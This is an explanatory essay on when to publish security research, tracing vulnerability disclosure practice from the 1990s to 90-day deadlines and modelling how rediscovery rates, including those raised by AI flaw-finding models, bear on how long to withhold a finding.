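# When to publish security research: findings that lose their value if held back, and findings that should wait

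## Security flaws and the ways of disclosing them

A vulnerability is a flaw in a computer system that lets someone do what the system's owner meant to prevent, such as reading another person's email or taking control of the machine. Vulnerability disclosure means telling whoever can repair the flaw and, sooner or later, the public. Programmers and security researchers have argued over how to do it since at least the early 1990s. They mostly disagree about how long to wait before telling the public and how much to reveal.

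A finder is the person, team or AI system that discovers a vulnerability. The vendor is whoever can fix the product, including the volunteers who maintain open-source software. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability, and active exploitation means that attackers are using one against real targets. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before the vendor has a fix. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prefer the broader word "flaw" for AI systems, which includes behaviour that breaks a safety policy even without an attacker.

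### The life of a vulnerability

*Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) is an early account of how vulnerabilities age, and later models build on it. It draws on the incident records of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a body at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated vulnerability reports since 1988. One of its cases, a small program called phf, went through every stage it describes.

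Phf, a program that came with the 1990s web servers Apache and NCSA HTTPd, let visitors look up names and telephone numbers through a web page. It filtered the visitor's text to remove characters that could start a second command, then put the text into a command for the server to run. The filter mistakenly let through one of these, the newline character. Anyone who put that character into a web address could make the server run their own commands, usually with full control of the machine. Search engines made it easy to find servers running phf.

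Jennifer Myers found the flaw and posted the details to a public mailing list on 5 February 1996. Somebody else may have found it before her. Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh point out that the date of first discovery is often unknowable, because a finder may tell no one. Within weeks, IBM, CERT/CC and the Australian emergency response team had issued advisories explaining how to correct the flaw. The first known script to automate the attack appeared in June. Reported break-ins did not rise much until August, six months after the correction was available, and they continued until November 1998.

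The flaw in phf was fixed soon after it was discovered, but some servers still lacked the fix more than two and a half years after its release. The delay between a fix's release and its installation by users is called the patch gap. Releasing a fix reduces the danger but does not end it, because careful organisations test a patch before they install it, others install it late, and some never do.

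The stages can come in a different order from the phf case. A flaw has to exist before anyone can discover it, and be discovered before anyone can disclose it, but after that the fix, the publicity and the exploit can come in any order. CERT/CC preferred a quiet report, then a fix, then a public advisory, with no exploit at all. Arbaugh and his co-authors rarely saw this happen. Their sample is skewed towards bad outcomes, since they picked the three vulnerabilities with the most recorded incidents, and the records include only what victims chose to report.

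### Telling the vendor and telling the public

The word "disclosure" can refer to two different acts. Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh used it both for a post to a mailing list and for a private message to the vendor. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), from the disclose.io project, separates the finder's first decision, whether to report the flaw to the organisation responsible, from the decision whether to disclose it to the public.

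The private report is nearly always urgent, because a vendor cannot start fixing a flaw it has not heard of. Each day of waiting also allows for rediscovery, in which someone else, who may be an attacker, finds the same flaw independently. A private report does the public no harm unless it leaks. When Google founded Project Zero, its team of full-time vulnerability researchers, Evans (2014) promised that the team would report to the vendor and no third parties, "in as close to real-time as possible". Finders have sometimes had reason to hesitate. In *Full Disclosure*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2001) recalled vendors who threatened researchers or ran smear campaigns against them. Such treatment hardly justifies withholding a finding, since the finder can report it through an intermediary such as CERT/CC.

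The private phase can involve more than two parties. A faulty component may be part of other companies' products, and CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* lists these "downstream vendors" among the stakeholders. Everyone told about the flaw then keeps an embargo, an agreement to stay silent until a certain date. Telling another party gives it time to prepare but adds a possible source of leaks. In 2001 CERT/CC gave vendors 45 days but passed vulnerability information to paying subscribers immediately, and Schneier thought such a group of insiders created its own problems.

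Publication is harder to time, partly because a publisher can reveal more or less about a flaw. The minimum is to say that a certain product has one. A fuller warning adds a workaround that users can apply before a fix arrives, such as switching off a service or restricting access to it. Publishing technical details goes further and would let a skilled reader reproduce the flaw. Exploit code lets nearly anyone use it. Schneier considered this last step a sharp break, because a program, once written, can be copied for free and run without skill.

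A second case in *Windows of Vulnerability* shows how quickly one level can give way to the next. On 10 July 1998, Terry Gray of the University of Washington announced that the university's mail-server software had a security problem and linked to a fix, but did not say what the problem was. Six days later, on 16 July, an anonymous writer posted the details and an exploit script to Bugtraq, a public mailing list for security flaws. CERT/CC published its advisory on 20 July. The anonymous writer may have already known of the flaw, or may have found it by comparing the corrected code with the old. CERT/CC describes withholding technical details as a way to slow that kind of reverse engineering until users have the fix.

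On his University of Maryland page, Arbaugh concluded that automating an attack drives break-ins more than disclosing the flaw does. The phf dates fit this, since the details had been public for four months before the first known script and for six before break-ins climbed. The finding is a good reason to decide separately whether to publish exploit code, but a weaker reason to think technical details are harmless, because whoever writes a script needs those details first.

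### Non-disclosure, full disclosure and coordinated disclosure

In *Full Disclosure and the Window of Exposure*, Schneier (2000) described the danger from a vulnerability as a curve over time. The danger is low while nobody knows of the flaw, rises as word spreads, jumps when someone publishes an attack tool, and falls slowly as users install the patch. Everyone in the dispute wants to reduce the area under that curve, either by limiting how many people know of the flaw or by shortening the time until the fix is in place.

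Non-disclosure relies entirely on secrecy. Those who know of a flaw keep it private permanently, sometimes under a contract. This is common in private testing programmes, where companies use outside researchers much as they would consultants. In a milder form, the vendor alone decides whether to publish. Most bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reports, still require this, according to *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure*. The argument for non-disclosure is that a flaw harms nobody while no attacker knows of it, whereas publication will inform some attackers and fail to reach some users.

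The best evidence for withholding exploit details comes from *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001) by Scott Culp, who ran Microsoft's security response centre. By his account, five worms (programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves) had done billions of dollars of damage in the preceding year. Each used a vulnerability for which someone had published step-by-step instructions, and some reused the published exploit code and even its file names. Patches had been available for up to a year beforehand, so the published details had evidently not frightened users into installing them. Culp also argued that administrators did not need the details to protect their systems, just as one can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache.

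Culp wanted finders to work with the vendor until a patch was ready and then to publish which products the flaw affected, how much damage it could do and how to protect against it, but not technical details or exploit code. The people who wrote the worms copied published code, but it is hard to say how much withholding it would have helped, because we don't know how many of them could have managed without it. Culp granted that skilled ones could.

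Full disclosure means publishing everything to everyone at once, often with no warning to the vendor. Its defenders argue that the finder may not have been first. Schneier wrote that attackers had sometimes known of a vulnerability for months or years before the vendor did, in which case secrecy keeps only the victims uninformed. Defenders also argue that a vendor can deny a vague claim or dismiss a scientific description as theoretical, but working code is hard to dismiss and lets outsiders check whether the patch works. Schneier's example was a break that Niels Ferguson had found in HDCP, Intel's system for encrypting digital video. Ferguson withheld it for fear of prosecution under American copyright law. Intel called the break theoretical and maintained that the system was secure, so prospective buyers could only choose whom to trust.

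After about eight years of experience with full disclosure, Schneier judged that it "helps much more than it hurts". He offered no measurements, and a year earlier he had conceded that it sometimes did more harm than good. Even in 2001 he wanted finders to give the vendor a few weeks' notice, and he agreed with Culp that distributing easy-to-use exploits was irresponsible. How much users benefit also depends on who they are. When Google wrote about disclosure in 2010, one commenter objected that immediate publication helps only administrators who understand the problem and can change their systems right away, without testing. Most home users do not follow security mailing lists.

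Most of the field has adopted coordinated disclosure as a compromise. The finder tells the vendor privately first and the public later, on a date that the two agree on or that the finder announces. CERT/CC argues that users deserve to know about flaws in the products they use, but that publishing before a remedy is available exposes them to attack. It dropped the older name, "responsible disclosure", because the word "responsible" draws attention to who is good and who is bad.

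Google complained in *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) that vendors were invoking responsible disclosure to put off fixes indefinitely, sometimes for years, while attackers using the same tools as researchers found the same flaws. Under coordinated disclosure, a finder who has promised to wait for a fix can never publish if the vendor doesn't produce one. A disclosure deadline prevents this by setting the number of days after the private report at which the finder will publish, whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw.

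### From secrecy to the 90-day deadline

In the early years of computing, people who found a flaw usually told only the vendor. After 1988 they could also tell CERT/CC, which verified the report, alerted the vendor and published once a fix existed. According to Schneier, vendors had no reason to hurry because they faced no publicity until the fix was ready, and many vulnerabilities stayed open for years.

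Bugtraq grew out of that frustration. A February 1994 message on the mailing list Commercialization & Privatization of the Internet (1994) agreed that CERT was the wrong venue for actual security problems and mentioned that Scott Chasin had started Bugtraq in late 1993. The surviving archive (Bugtraq, 1993) begins on 16 November of that year. The welcome message to subscribers (Bugtraq, 1995) promised detailed discussion of holes in the Unix operating system: "what they are, how to exploit, and what to do to fix them". Some subscribers disliked this. By December 1994, Hartman (1994), in *full-disclosure list*, had proposed a separate list for the quarrel over full disclosure, which he said kept coming up.

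CERT/CC moved towards its critics in 2000. *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000) announced on 3 October that from 9 October the centre would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. It could publish earlier or later in special circumstances, such as active exploitation, an unusually serious or trivial threat, or a flaw whose repair required changing an established standard. The centre would still not publish exploit code because, in its experience, the people exploits help are few compared with those attackers harm with them, Government Technology reported. The same report quoted Allan Paller, research director of a security training institute, who objected that the "bad guys don't need 45 days". The 45-day rule remains in CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

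The dispute continued after the announcement. Culp's essay came out a year later, and in July 2002 a group who thought Bugtraq had changed for the worse founded a new, unmoderated list called Full-Disclosure. In 2010 Google proposed 60 days as a reasonable upper limit for fixing critical flaws in widely deployed software, with a shorter deadline where attackers appeared to know of the flaw already. In an update that September, Google explained that it had based the limit on how long users should go without the information they need to protect themselves, for instance by disabling the affected service. It did not mean to punish slow vendors, and it accepted that some fixes take longer.

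Project Zero followed in July 2014. In the founding announcement, Evans wrote only of getting fixes to users "in a reasonable time", without giving a number of days. The following February, Google (2015) wrote that Project Zero had held to a 90-day deadline and that the rest of the company would now do the same. Google called this a middle course. CERT/CC allowed 45 days, Yahoo 90, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from researchers, 120. According to *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure*, 90 days then became the common reference point. Project Zero later added 30 days for users to install a fix when the vendor has one ready in time. In the 2015 post, Google also defended having a deadline at all. It said, without giving figures, that attackers invest considerably more in finding flaws than defenders do, so skilled attackers often already know of a flaw when a researcher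 finds it in a prominent product.

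## How the value of a finding changes while it is held back

In 2015, Google defended disclosure deadlines partly by arguing that skilled attackers often know of a flaw before a researcher reports it. The researcher can rarely tell whether they do, and attackers who don't yet know of the flaw may discover it while the finding is held back.

### Warnings, methods and general lessons

A warning is worth most before anyone has attacked, when it can help every user who promptly applies a workaround or installs the fix. Once attacks have begun, it does nothing for people whose machines the attackers already control, but it still helps the rest for a while. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites an estimate that a previously unknown flaw stays unpatched for a median of nine days and a mean of 34 after an attack on it is detected.

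Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, treats security as a race in which finding a flaw has value only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used it. On this view, a report can be worth little because attackers have already finished exploiting the flaw or because they would never have found it.

In *On the Desirability of Possible Histories*, the coordinators at CERT/CC tried to rank the orders in which six events can happen: the vendor learns of the flaw, the fix is ready, users install it, the public learns of the flaw, an exploit becomes public, and attacks begin. The worst of the 70 possible orders begins with attacks. In the best, the vendor learns of the flaw first and attacks come last, after users have installed the fix.

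Two of the preferences behind this ranking can conflict: CERT/CC wants a fix to be ready before the public learns of a flaw, and it wants the public to know before attacks begin. If no fix exists and attacks could start any day, publishing means the public learns of the flaw before it can be fixed, while waiting risks attacks that the public doesn't know to expect. CERT/CC's *What Does Success Mean in CVD?* (CVD is coordinated vulnerability disclosure) explains that telling the public also tells attackers, but that most users have to hear of a flaw before they will install the fix. CERT/CC acknowledges that it ranks only the order of events, not the time between them, so the ranking can't be used to decide whether to publish on day 30 or day 90.

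A finder can ease the conflict by releasing different parts of a finding at different times. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it named the vendor, the product and the date of the deadline within about a week of each report (Willis, 2025). The technical details stayed private under the existing 90-day rule. These notices give users little to act on and give attackers only a hint about where to look.

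Methods keep their value much longer than warnings, because no single fix makes them useless. For example, in 2004 Halvar Flake published a technique for locating a flaw by comparing the corrected program with the old version. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) still counts this kind of comparison among an attacker's main routes to an exploit. Had Flake waited three months, defenders would have lost three months of use out of more than twenty years. This durability is a reason not to rush publication, but it doesn't make a method harmless, because attackers can use it for just as long.

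The general lesson in a finding keeps its value longest. The phf flaw of 1996 stopped mattering when people stopped running phf, but programmers can still learn from it why they shouldn't paste a visitor's text into a command. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) defends attack papers at security conferences on similar grounds, arguing that publishing a vulnerability with some added insight leads to better designs. This is an observation about the field, not a measurement, but it fits cases like phf well. The lesson loses very little value if the finder holds it back until the fix is out.

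Attackers can also lose by waiting. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled the choice between using an exploit now and saving it for a bigger prize. An exploit's persistence is the chance that it will still work a year later if unused. In their example, the prize each year is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 6, and using the exploit halves its chance of surviving. An exploit with 10% persistence is worth at most 3.7, and its owner should use it immediately, however small the prize. With 100% persistence it is worth 7.7, and the owner should wait for a prize of at least 4. Criminals who steal card numbers should never wait, because their prize is much the same every year. So when defenders get better at finding flaws, attackers have a reason to use the exploits they already hold sooner.

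### Why the best deadline lies between zero and never

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) gives the standard economic account of the disclosure deadline. In its model, a social planner, representing a body such as CERT/CC, sets a protected period during which the vendor can work on the flaw before the public hears of it. The vendor, knowing the deadline, chooses when to release the fix. The planner predicts how the vendor will respond to each possible deadline and chooses the one with the lowest cost to society.

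A vendor under no pressure to fix a flaw will tend to take longer than its customers would like. Fixing it quickly takes engineers away from other work and risks a bad patch. The vendor bears those consequences, while most of the losses from attacks fall on its customers. Publication makes attacks more likely and makes it obvious who has failed to act, so the vendor has a reason to finish before the publication date. An earlier date can therefore lead to an earlier fix, up to the point where the vendor cannot work any faster.

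The best deadline therefore lies between immediate publication and permanent secrecy, long enough for the vendor to produce a fix and short enough to make it hurry. This result depends on vendors responding to pressure, as later measurements suggest they do. It doesn't establish a specific deadline, such as 45 or 90 days, because the right length depends on how quickly vendors can work and how quickly attackers find flaws independently.

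Later models included more decisions by attackers and users. In Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2019), an attacker decides whether to search for new flaws, and users decide whether an update is worth the trouble of installing. Releasing the update discloses the flaw. Canann found that disclosure can be the best policy only when searching takes the attacker little effort. If it takes a lot of effort, the update may reveal a flaw to an attacker who would otherwise have had none to use against the people who don't install it.

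Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2026), in *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, point out that if vendors could fix flaws almost instantly, the private period would shrink and hardly matter. When fixes are slow to reach users, secrecy does more to contain the danger, but it also leaves users uninformed for longer. They argue that AI could shorten or lengthen the private period, because it helps draft patches faster but also creates more work in checking reports.

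### When waiting gives defenders a head start

According to Landolt and colleagues, coordinated disclosure works under three conditions. Attackers must not already know of the flaw. The vendor must finish the fix before someone else finds the flaw independently. And users must have time to install the released fix before attackers can turn it into an exploit.

Landolt and colleagues think AI is weakening all of these. AI agents let many people find the same flaw cheaply, and the time from fix to exploit has fallen from days or weeks to hours. Silvanovich (2026), in Project Zero's *Policy and Disclosure*, goes further, calling zero time between fix and exploit "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". Project Zero has therefore stopped allowing an extra 30 days for users to install fixes.

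If attackers already know about a flaw, keeping it secret does little to protect users, who need a warning at once. If attackers can work out the flaw from the fix, it is still worth keeping the flaw secret until the fix is released, but not for long afterwards.

*The Oracle's Gambit* then models the race as a game in weekly rounds. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, while the defender has to find it, write, test and release a patch, and then wait for users to install it. Landolt and colleagues estimated each side's weekly chance of completing a step with a given AI model by giving benchmark results to a panel of five "experts", all played by a language model. When both sides use Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding flaws, the panel's estimates imply that the attacker needs about seven weeks on average and the defender about ten.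 A vendor that receives a private report can skip the search, which cuts its time to about seven weeks and makes the race roughly even. Users must still install the fix after that. Nobody measured these rates, so the comparison is more useful for showing what a private report contributes than for predicting actual times.

The paper is mainly about the release of the AI model itself, which is a case of holding back a method. If both sides get each new model at the same time, the frequency of attacks in the game rises from 0.27 to 0.34 as the models improve, and defenders end up hardly better off. If defenders get the newest model first, the frequency drops to 0.26. For Mythos Preview, the best head start was 24 rounds, or about 168 days, though this depends on an assumed penalty for delay. So a method can be worth withholding even though it keeps its value, provided that defenders can use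 it in the meantime.

Anthropic tried something like this in April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview to a group of large American firms for defensive work through Project Glasswing. Mosk compared these firms mainly with Chinese technology firms, which had no access. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures, and the chance that attackers were already using a flaw when it became public fell by about 70%. But the number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change, so by Mosk's own standard it is unclear how many of the extra flaws attackers would ever have found. If attackers were only months from finding some of them, the benefit would show up later.

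### A worked example

A simple model gives a feel for what a wait costs. The figures in it are illustrative.

Suppose that on each day a flaw stays secret, attackers who do not yet know of it have the same small chance r of finding it. The probability that they know of it by day t is then 1 − e^(−rt). Adding up that probability for every day until a fix arrives on day F gives the expected number of days on which attackers know of the flaw and no fix exists:

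F − (1 − e^(−rF))/r

If a vendor needs 90 days to fix a flaw that attackers have a 20% chance of finding within a year, the expected exposure, meaning the average time attackers have the flaw before the fix, is about 2.4 days. About 95 times in 100, attackers do not find the flaw before the fix, and in the remaining cases they have it for about 45 days on average. If attackers instead have a 50% chance of finding the flaw within 90 days, the expected exposure is about 25 days. Both rates are well above the 3–5% over three years that Axelrod and Iliev quoted for browser flaws in 2014, long before AI tools were used to find flaws.

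Suppose the finder publishes everything on day 30, whether or not a fix exists. If the fix is ready by then, users are exposed only to attackers who found the flaw during those 30 days. If the vendor still takes 90 days, every attacker can use the flaw for the last 60.

| | 20% rediscovery in a year | 50% rediscovery in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy until a fix on day 90 | 2.4 days | 25 days |
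| Publication on day 30, fix ready | 0.3 days | 3.2 days |
| Publication on day 30, fix on day 90 | 60 days | 63 days |
| Share of vendors that must meet the deadline for it to pay | 96% | 64% |

With slow rediscovery, a vendor that meets the deadline spares its users about 2.2 days of exposure, and one that misses it adds about 58. One miss cancels out the gain from about 27 successes, so the deadline reduces overall exposure only if about 96% of vendors meet it. With fast rediscovery, a success spares users about 22 days and a miss adds about 38, so 64% is enough. These percentages apply to vendors that would otherwise have taken 90 days. A vendor that would have finished within 30 days anyway gains nothing from the deadline.

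By the same arithmetic, full disclosure on day zero beats secrecy only if the shock of publication gets a fix out in less than 2.4 days when rediscovery is slow, or less than 25 days when it is fast. Project Zero plans a 60-day deadline from February 2027, before moving to 30 days in January 2028. For the 60-day deadline to beat secrecy, the share of vendors that meet it must still be about 96% with slow rediscovery, but only 56% with fast rediscovery. In both the simple model and Canann's, the case for publishing grows stronger as flaws become easier for attackers to find.

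Severity makes no difference to these percentages, because doubling the damage a flaw does per day doubles both the gain from a met deadline and the loss from a missed one. Silvanovich gives a related reason for applying the same deadline to every flaw that Project Zero reports: severity affects the harm to users but not the likelihood that attackers will find the flaw. That may be too simple, because attackers presumably look hardest for the flaws that would help them most.

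### What the example leaves out

A flaw that one group has rediscovered is usually less dangerous than one that anybody can read about, but the formula treats a day of either as equally harmful. Mosk cites a 2012 study by Bilge and Dumitras as showing that attacks on a flaw can increase by several orders of magnitude after disclosure. Allowing for this makes early publication look worse. If a day after publication does ten times as much harm as a day of private knowledge, the share of vendors that must meet the 30-day deadline rises from 96% to 99.6% if rediscovery is slow, and from 64% to 96% if it is fast. The increase in attacks probably overstates the increase in harm, since an attacker with a private exploit can save it for the most valuable targets, as Axelrod and Iliev would advise.

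Workarounds, by contrast, favor earlier publication, because an administrator can switch off the affected service before a fix is ready. CERT/CC writes that the public can take no action until then, which is true of most people at home but not of such administrators. If half of all users could protect themselves from the day of publication, the required share would fall to about 93% with slow rediscovery and 27% with fast. The benefit varies greatly between products, because a company can do without a telephone directory for two months but hardly without its email.

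The count in the example also ends when the vendor releases a fix, although users may install it much later. Landolt and colleagues use an average of 63 days for this delay. If attackers can work out the flaw from the fix at once, as Silvanovich assumes, the delay adds the same danger whether or not the finder published beforehand, and the required shares stay the same. If attackers need the published details, the delay favours waiting, because a finder who releases them on day 30, just as the fix comes out, makes it easy to attack everyone who has not yet installed it. With slow rediscovery, the gain from a met deadline is only 2.2 days, so three extra days of such attacks would outweigh that gain even if every vendor were on time.

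Finally, vendors have to handle many flaws at once. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) treats fixing as a queue with limited staff. When AI tools bring in reports faster than the staff can handle them, the backlog grows, and the overloaded staff get worse at picking out the urgent reports. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year. A longer queue weakens the case for a short deadline because fewer vendors can fix flaws on time, while the share that must do so to justify the deadline stays the same. Large firms seem to be coping so far. Mosk found that the firms with early access to Mythos Preview fixed flaws as quickly as before, even though they were disclosing more than twice as many. But those firms can afford large security teams, so the result may not apply to volunteers who maintain open-source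 software.

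## How likely attackers are to find the same flaw

In the worked example, a 90-day wait led to about two days of exposure for users when rediscovery was slow and 25 when it was fast. The case for waiting therefore depends on the actual rate of rediscovery, especially by attackers. That rate is hard to measure because attackers do not report the flaws they find. Project Zero (2019) wrote that it could not be sure whether an attacker had already found a flaw it reported, but knew that this happened "regularly enough to factor into our disclosure policy".

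Researchers have had to estimate indirectly how likely attackers are to find the same flaw. Some count how often two people report the same flaw to a vendor. Others take a private collection of exploits and check how many of the underlying flaws later become public. A study of each kind came out in 2017, and their rediscovery rates for the first 90 days differed by a factor of ten or more.

### A private collection of exploits

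*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, covers more than 200 exploits from a private group referred to as BUSBY. The collection spans 2002 to 2016, and more than half of the flaws in it were still unknown to the public at the end of that period.

An organisation that stockpiles exploits will check its stock from time to time and discard those whose flaws have become public. Ablon and Bogart simulated this by dividing the 14 years into equal intervals. For each interval, they calculated the share of the stock whose flaws other people had found and disclosed by the end, then removed those exploits. The median share was 5.76% with yearly checks and 0.87% with checks every 90 days. If the group had never removed any exploits, 40% would have been public by the end of the 14 years.

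The 90-day figure needs care because many short intervals in a small collection contain no discoveries, which pulls the median down. With 30-day intervals, the median was zero. Ablon and Bogart's estimate of how long exploits last also implies a higher yearly rate than their 5.76%. From the 127 exploits with usable dates, they calculated an average life of 6.9 years, assuming a constant risk of discovery. On that assumption, about 13% of flaws become public within a year and 3.5% within 90 days. The two calculations need not agree, since they use different subsets of the data and the lifespans may include some flaws that the group published itself. Still, 5.76% looks more like a low estimate than an upper limit.

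### Duplicate reports to vendors

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted duplicate reports among 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity. The vulnerabilities came from the records of OpenSSL (a library that encrypts web traffic), Android and two browsers. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two separate parties had reported it.

| Software | Period | Vulnerabilities | With a duplicate | Rate |
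|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Within three months of the first report, someone else had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws. In both products, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within the first month.

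These figures correct a first version from July 2017, which relied on the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's bug database. In *What You See Is What You Get* (2017), Herr and Schneier admitted that many of those duplicates came from Google's automated testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw twice, so they rechecked the records by hand. They also withdrew a claim about the National Security Agency (NSA). Herr and colleagues had suggested in the original abstract that rediscovery of flaws the American government kept secret might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected each year. There is no systematic public account of which flaws the government holds, so they could not tell whether their rediscovery rates applied to those flaws.

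Even the corrected count has errors in both directions. It misses rediscoveries made after a fix comes out, when people have little reason to report the flaw, and some open-source projects release a fix in only a week. Vendors also forget to record duplicates. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until a Google researcher and the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it within days of each other in 2014. OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher, so the 3.5% in the table leaves out the library's best-known case of rediscovery. Something similar happened later when two teams arrived at the same attack for extracting a language model's parameters.

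On the other hand, bounty hunters sometimes report one flaw under several names. Also, when a well-known researcher publishes a flaw in a component, others start looking there, so what they find is not strictly independent.

### Why the two studies disagree

Most of the gap probably comes from who was searching. People who report flaws to Google and Mozilla look at the same products for the same bounties, often with the same tools. A group that builds exploits for covert use wants different flaws and looks for them in different ways. Ablon and Bogart point out that automated testing often finds different flaws from those people find by reading code. The products differed too. About 60% of the RAND exploits worked against closed-source software, mostly Microsoft's, while Herr and colleagues studied only open-source projects.

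Neither study gives quite the number that a finder needs. Ablon and Bogart measured how many of a private group's flaws the public finds, whereas a finder wants to know how many publicly reported flaws such groups hold. Suppose a group holds 200 flaws, and outsiders report 12 of them in a year, along with 1,988 others in the same products. The outsiders have found 6% of the group's flaws, but the group held only 0.6% of the 2,000 flaws reported. But there may be many such groups. If there were 20, all the same size and working independently, the chance that at least one held a given reported flaw would be about 11%. Ablon, in slides also titled *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, acknowledged that comparing several private collections with each other would be ideal.

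A leak of NSA exploits by a group called the Shadow Brokers allowed a very small check of this kind. Other attackers had already used one of the five serious vulnerabilities (20%) before the leak. Herr and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from that figure, since nobody outside the agency knows how much of its stock leaked.

Still, the studies narrow the range. With RAND's yearly rate, the formula from the worked example gives an average of about 0.7 days of added exposure for users from a 90-day wait. With the three-month rates, it gives about four days for Chrome and about nine for Android, or closer to twelve after accounting for most rediscoveries coming early. The Chrome and Android figures treat everyone who rediscovered a flaw as an attacker, although the people in the data were reporting flaws to be fixed. So before AI tools, most products were probably closer to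 the slow case than to the fast one, and 90 days of secrecy added little exposure as long as the vendor used the time to write a fix.

A low rate of rediscovery can also make fixing flaws look less worthwhile. Ablon and Bogart noted that little overlap may mean that software contains so many flaws that removing one leaves attackers with plenty of others. But *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) used the probability of rediscovery in Firefox and Chromium, the open-source core of Chrome, to measure how hard flaws are to find, and concluded that finding and patching them does make it harder for attackers to find others.

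### What changed when AI began to find flaws

All of those rates come from before AI models could find serious flaws by themselves. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (16 November 2026), Anthropic wrote that it was "seeing a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery" as models improved, and gave this as one of its reasons for cutting its deadline for serious flaws from 90 days to 30. It gave no figure for the old rate or the new one, so outsiders cannot tell whether its finders have moved all the way from the slow case to the fast case or only part of the way.

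Other people who handle reports describe the same trend, also without giving a rate. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) listed duplicates among the problems facing curl, his widely used program for transferring data, and linked them to several people running the same tools. Silvanovich reports that Project Zero is finding flaws faster, which shows that searching has become easier, but not how often two searchers find the same flaw.

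Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, took the argument furthest. Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, argues that embargoes matter much less than they did because attackers "can ask their own LLM" (large language model) instead of waiting for someone to publish. He adds that attackers probably have the same trouble as defenders in working out which of a model's reports are real. If so, an attacker may have a real flaw in a long list of candidates for weeks without knowing it.

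A test by the security company Echo seems at first to contradict this. Mitchell (2026) reported in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that Echo had Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.3 search the same three open-source projects. After Echo removed repeats and false alarms, 121 potential issues remained. All three models found one of them, exactly two models found 20, and only one model found each of the other 100.

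The overlap is larger when counted by finding instead of by issue. The three models made 143 findings across the 121 issues, because more than one model found some of them. For 43 of those findings (30%), at least one of the other two models found the same issue. That rate is higher than any of the duplicate-report rates Herr and colleagues found for the four products, even with only two other searchers. The comparison is rough because the models reported potential issues, not confirmed vulnerabilities.

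Attackers can also search more than once. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether models weaker than the best available could find real vulnerabilities that AI had already discovered. The models could find most of them, but only over multiple runs. Four runs found about 12 to 20 more vulnerabilities per model than one run did, and spreading the runs across different models helped further, because the models missed different vulnerabilities. The test was easier than an attacker's search would be, since it gave each model the files that contained the flaws.

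A single run of a model is usually enough to find some flaws. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) ran each model five times on the same code. Of the 158 model findings that the company Snyk's scanner also reports, 134 appeared in all five runs. Only 14% of the models' other reports did, and about half appeared just once. Many of these other reports may have been false alarms, but finding any real flaws among them was partly a matter of luck.

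These experiments suggest that a rediscovery rate is now hard to interpret without the number of searches that produced it. If each search has a 5% chance of finding a certain flaw, 20 independent searches have a 64% chance of finding it. Real searches are less independent, particularly when they use the same model. Even so, small overlaps in single tests are compatible with the rise that Anthropic describes, because more people are now searching.

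RAND's low rate was probably partly due to private groups and public researchers using different methods. AI also makes that difference smaller, because attackers can now use much the same models as everyone else. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI's abilities in vulnerability research, reports that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 wrote working exploits for browser flaws at close to the rate of Claude Mythos Preview. GLM 5.3 was released in August 2026, only four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it had restricted access to because of such abilities.

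### Project Glasswing as a test

Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave out that access, offers some evidence about attackers. It began on 7 April 2026 with twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic. IBM joined in May, and Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in June. Participants could use Mythos Preview on their own code and on open-source software. Given a program and a short instruction, the model reads the code, looks for possible flaws, tests them and returns a report with a working exploit. In an American government test of exploit writing, it scored 57.2, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's best public model and 21.4 for GLM-5.2, one of the strongest Chinese models at the time.

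Mosk used the launch as a natural experiment, comparing the twelve partners and IBM with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. Anthropic bars Chinese-owned companies from all its models, so none of those firms could have joined. If the two groups' disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same rate, any difference in growth after April is the effect of access. As a check, he pretended that the launch had happened a year earlier and found no effect.

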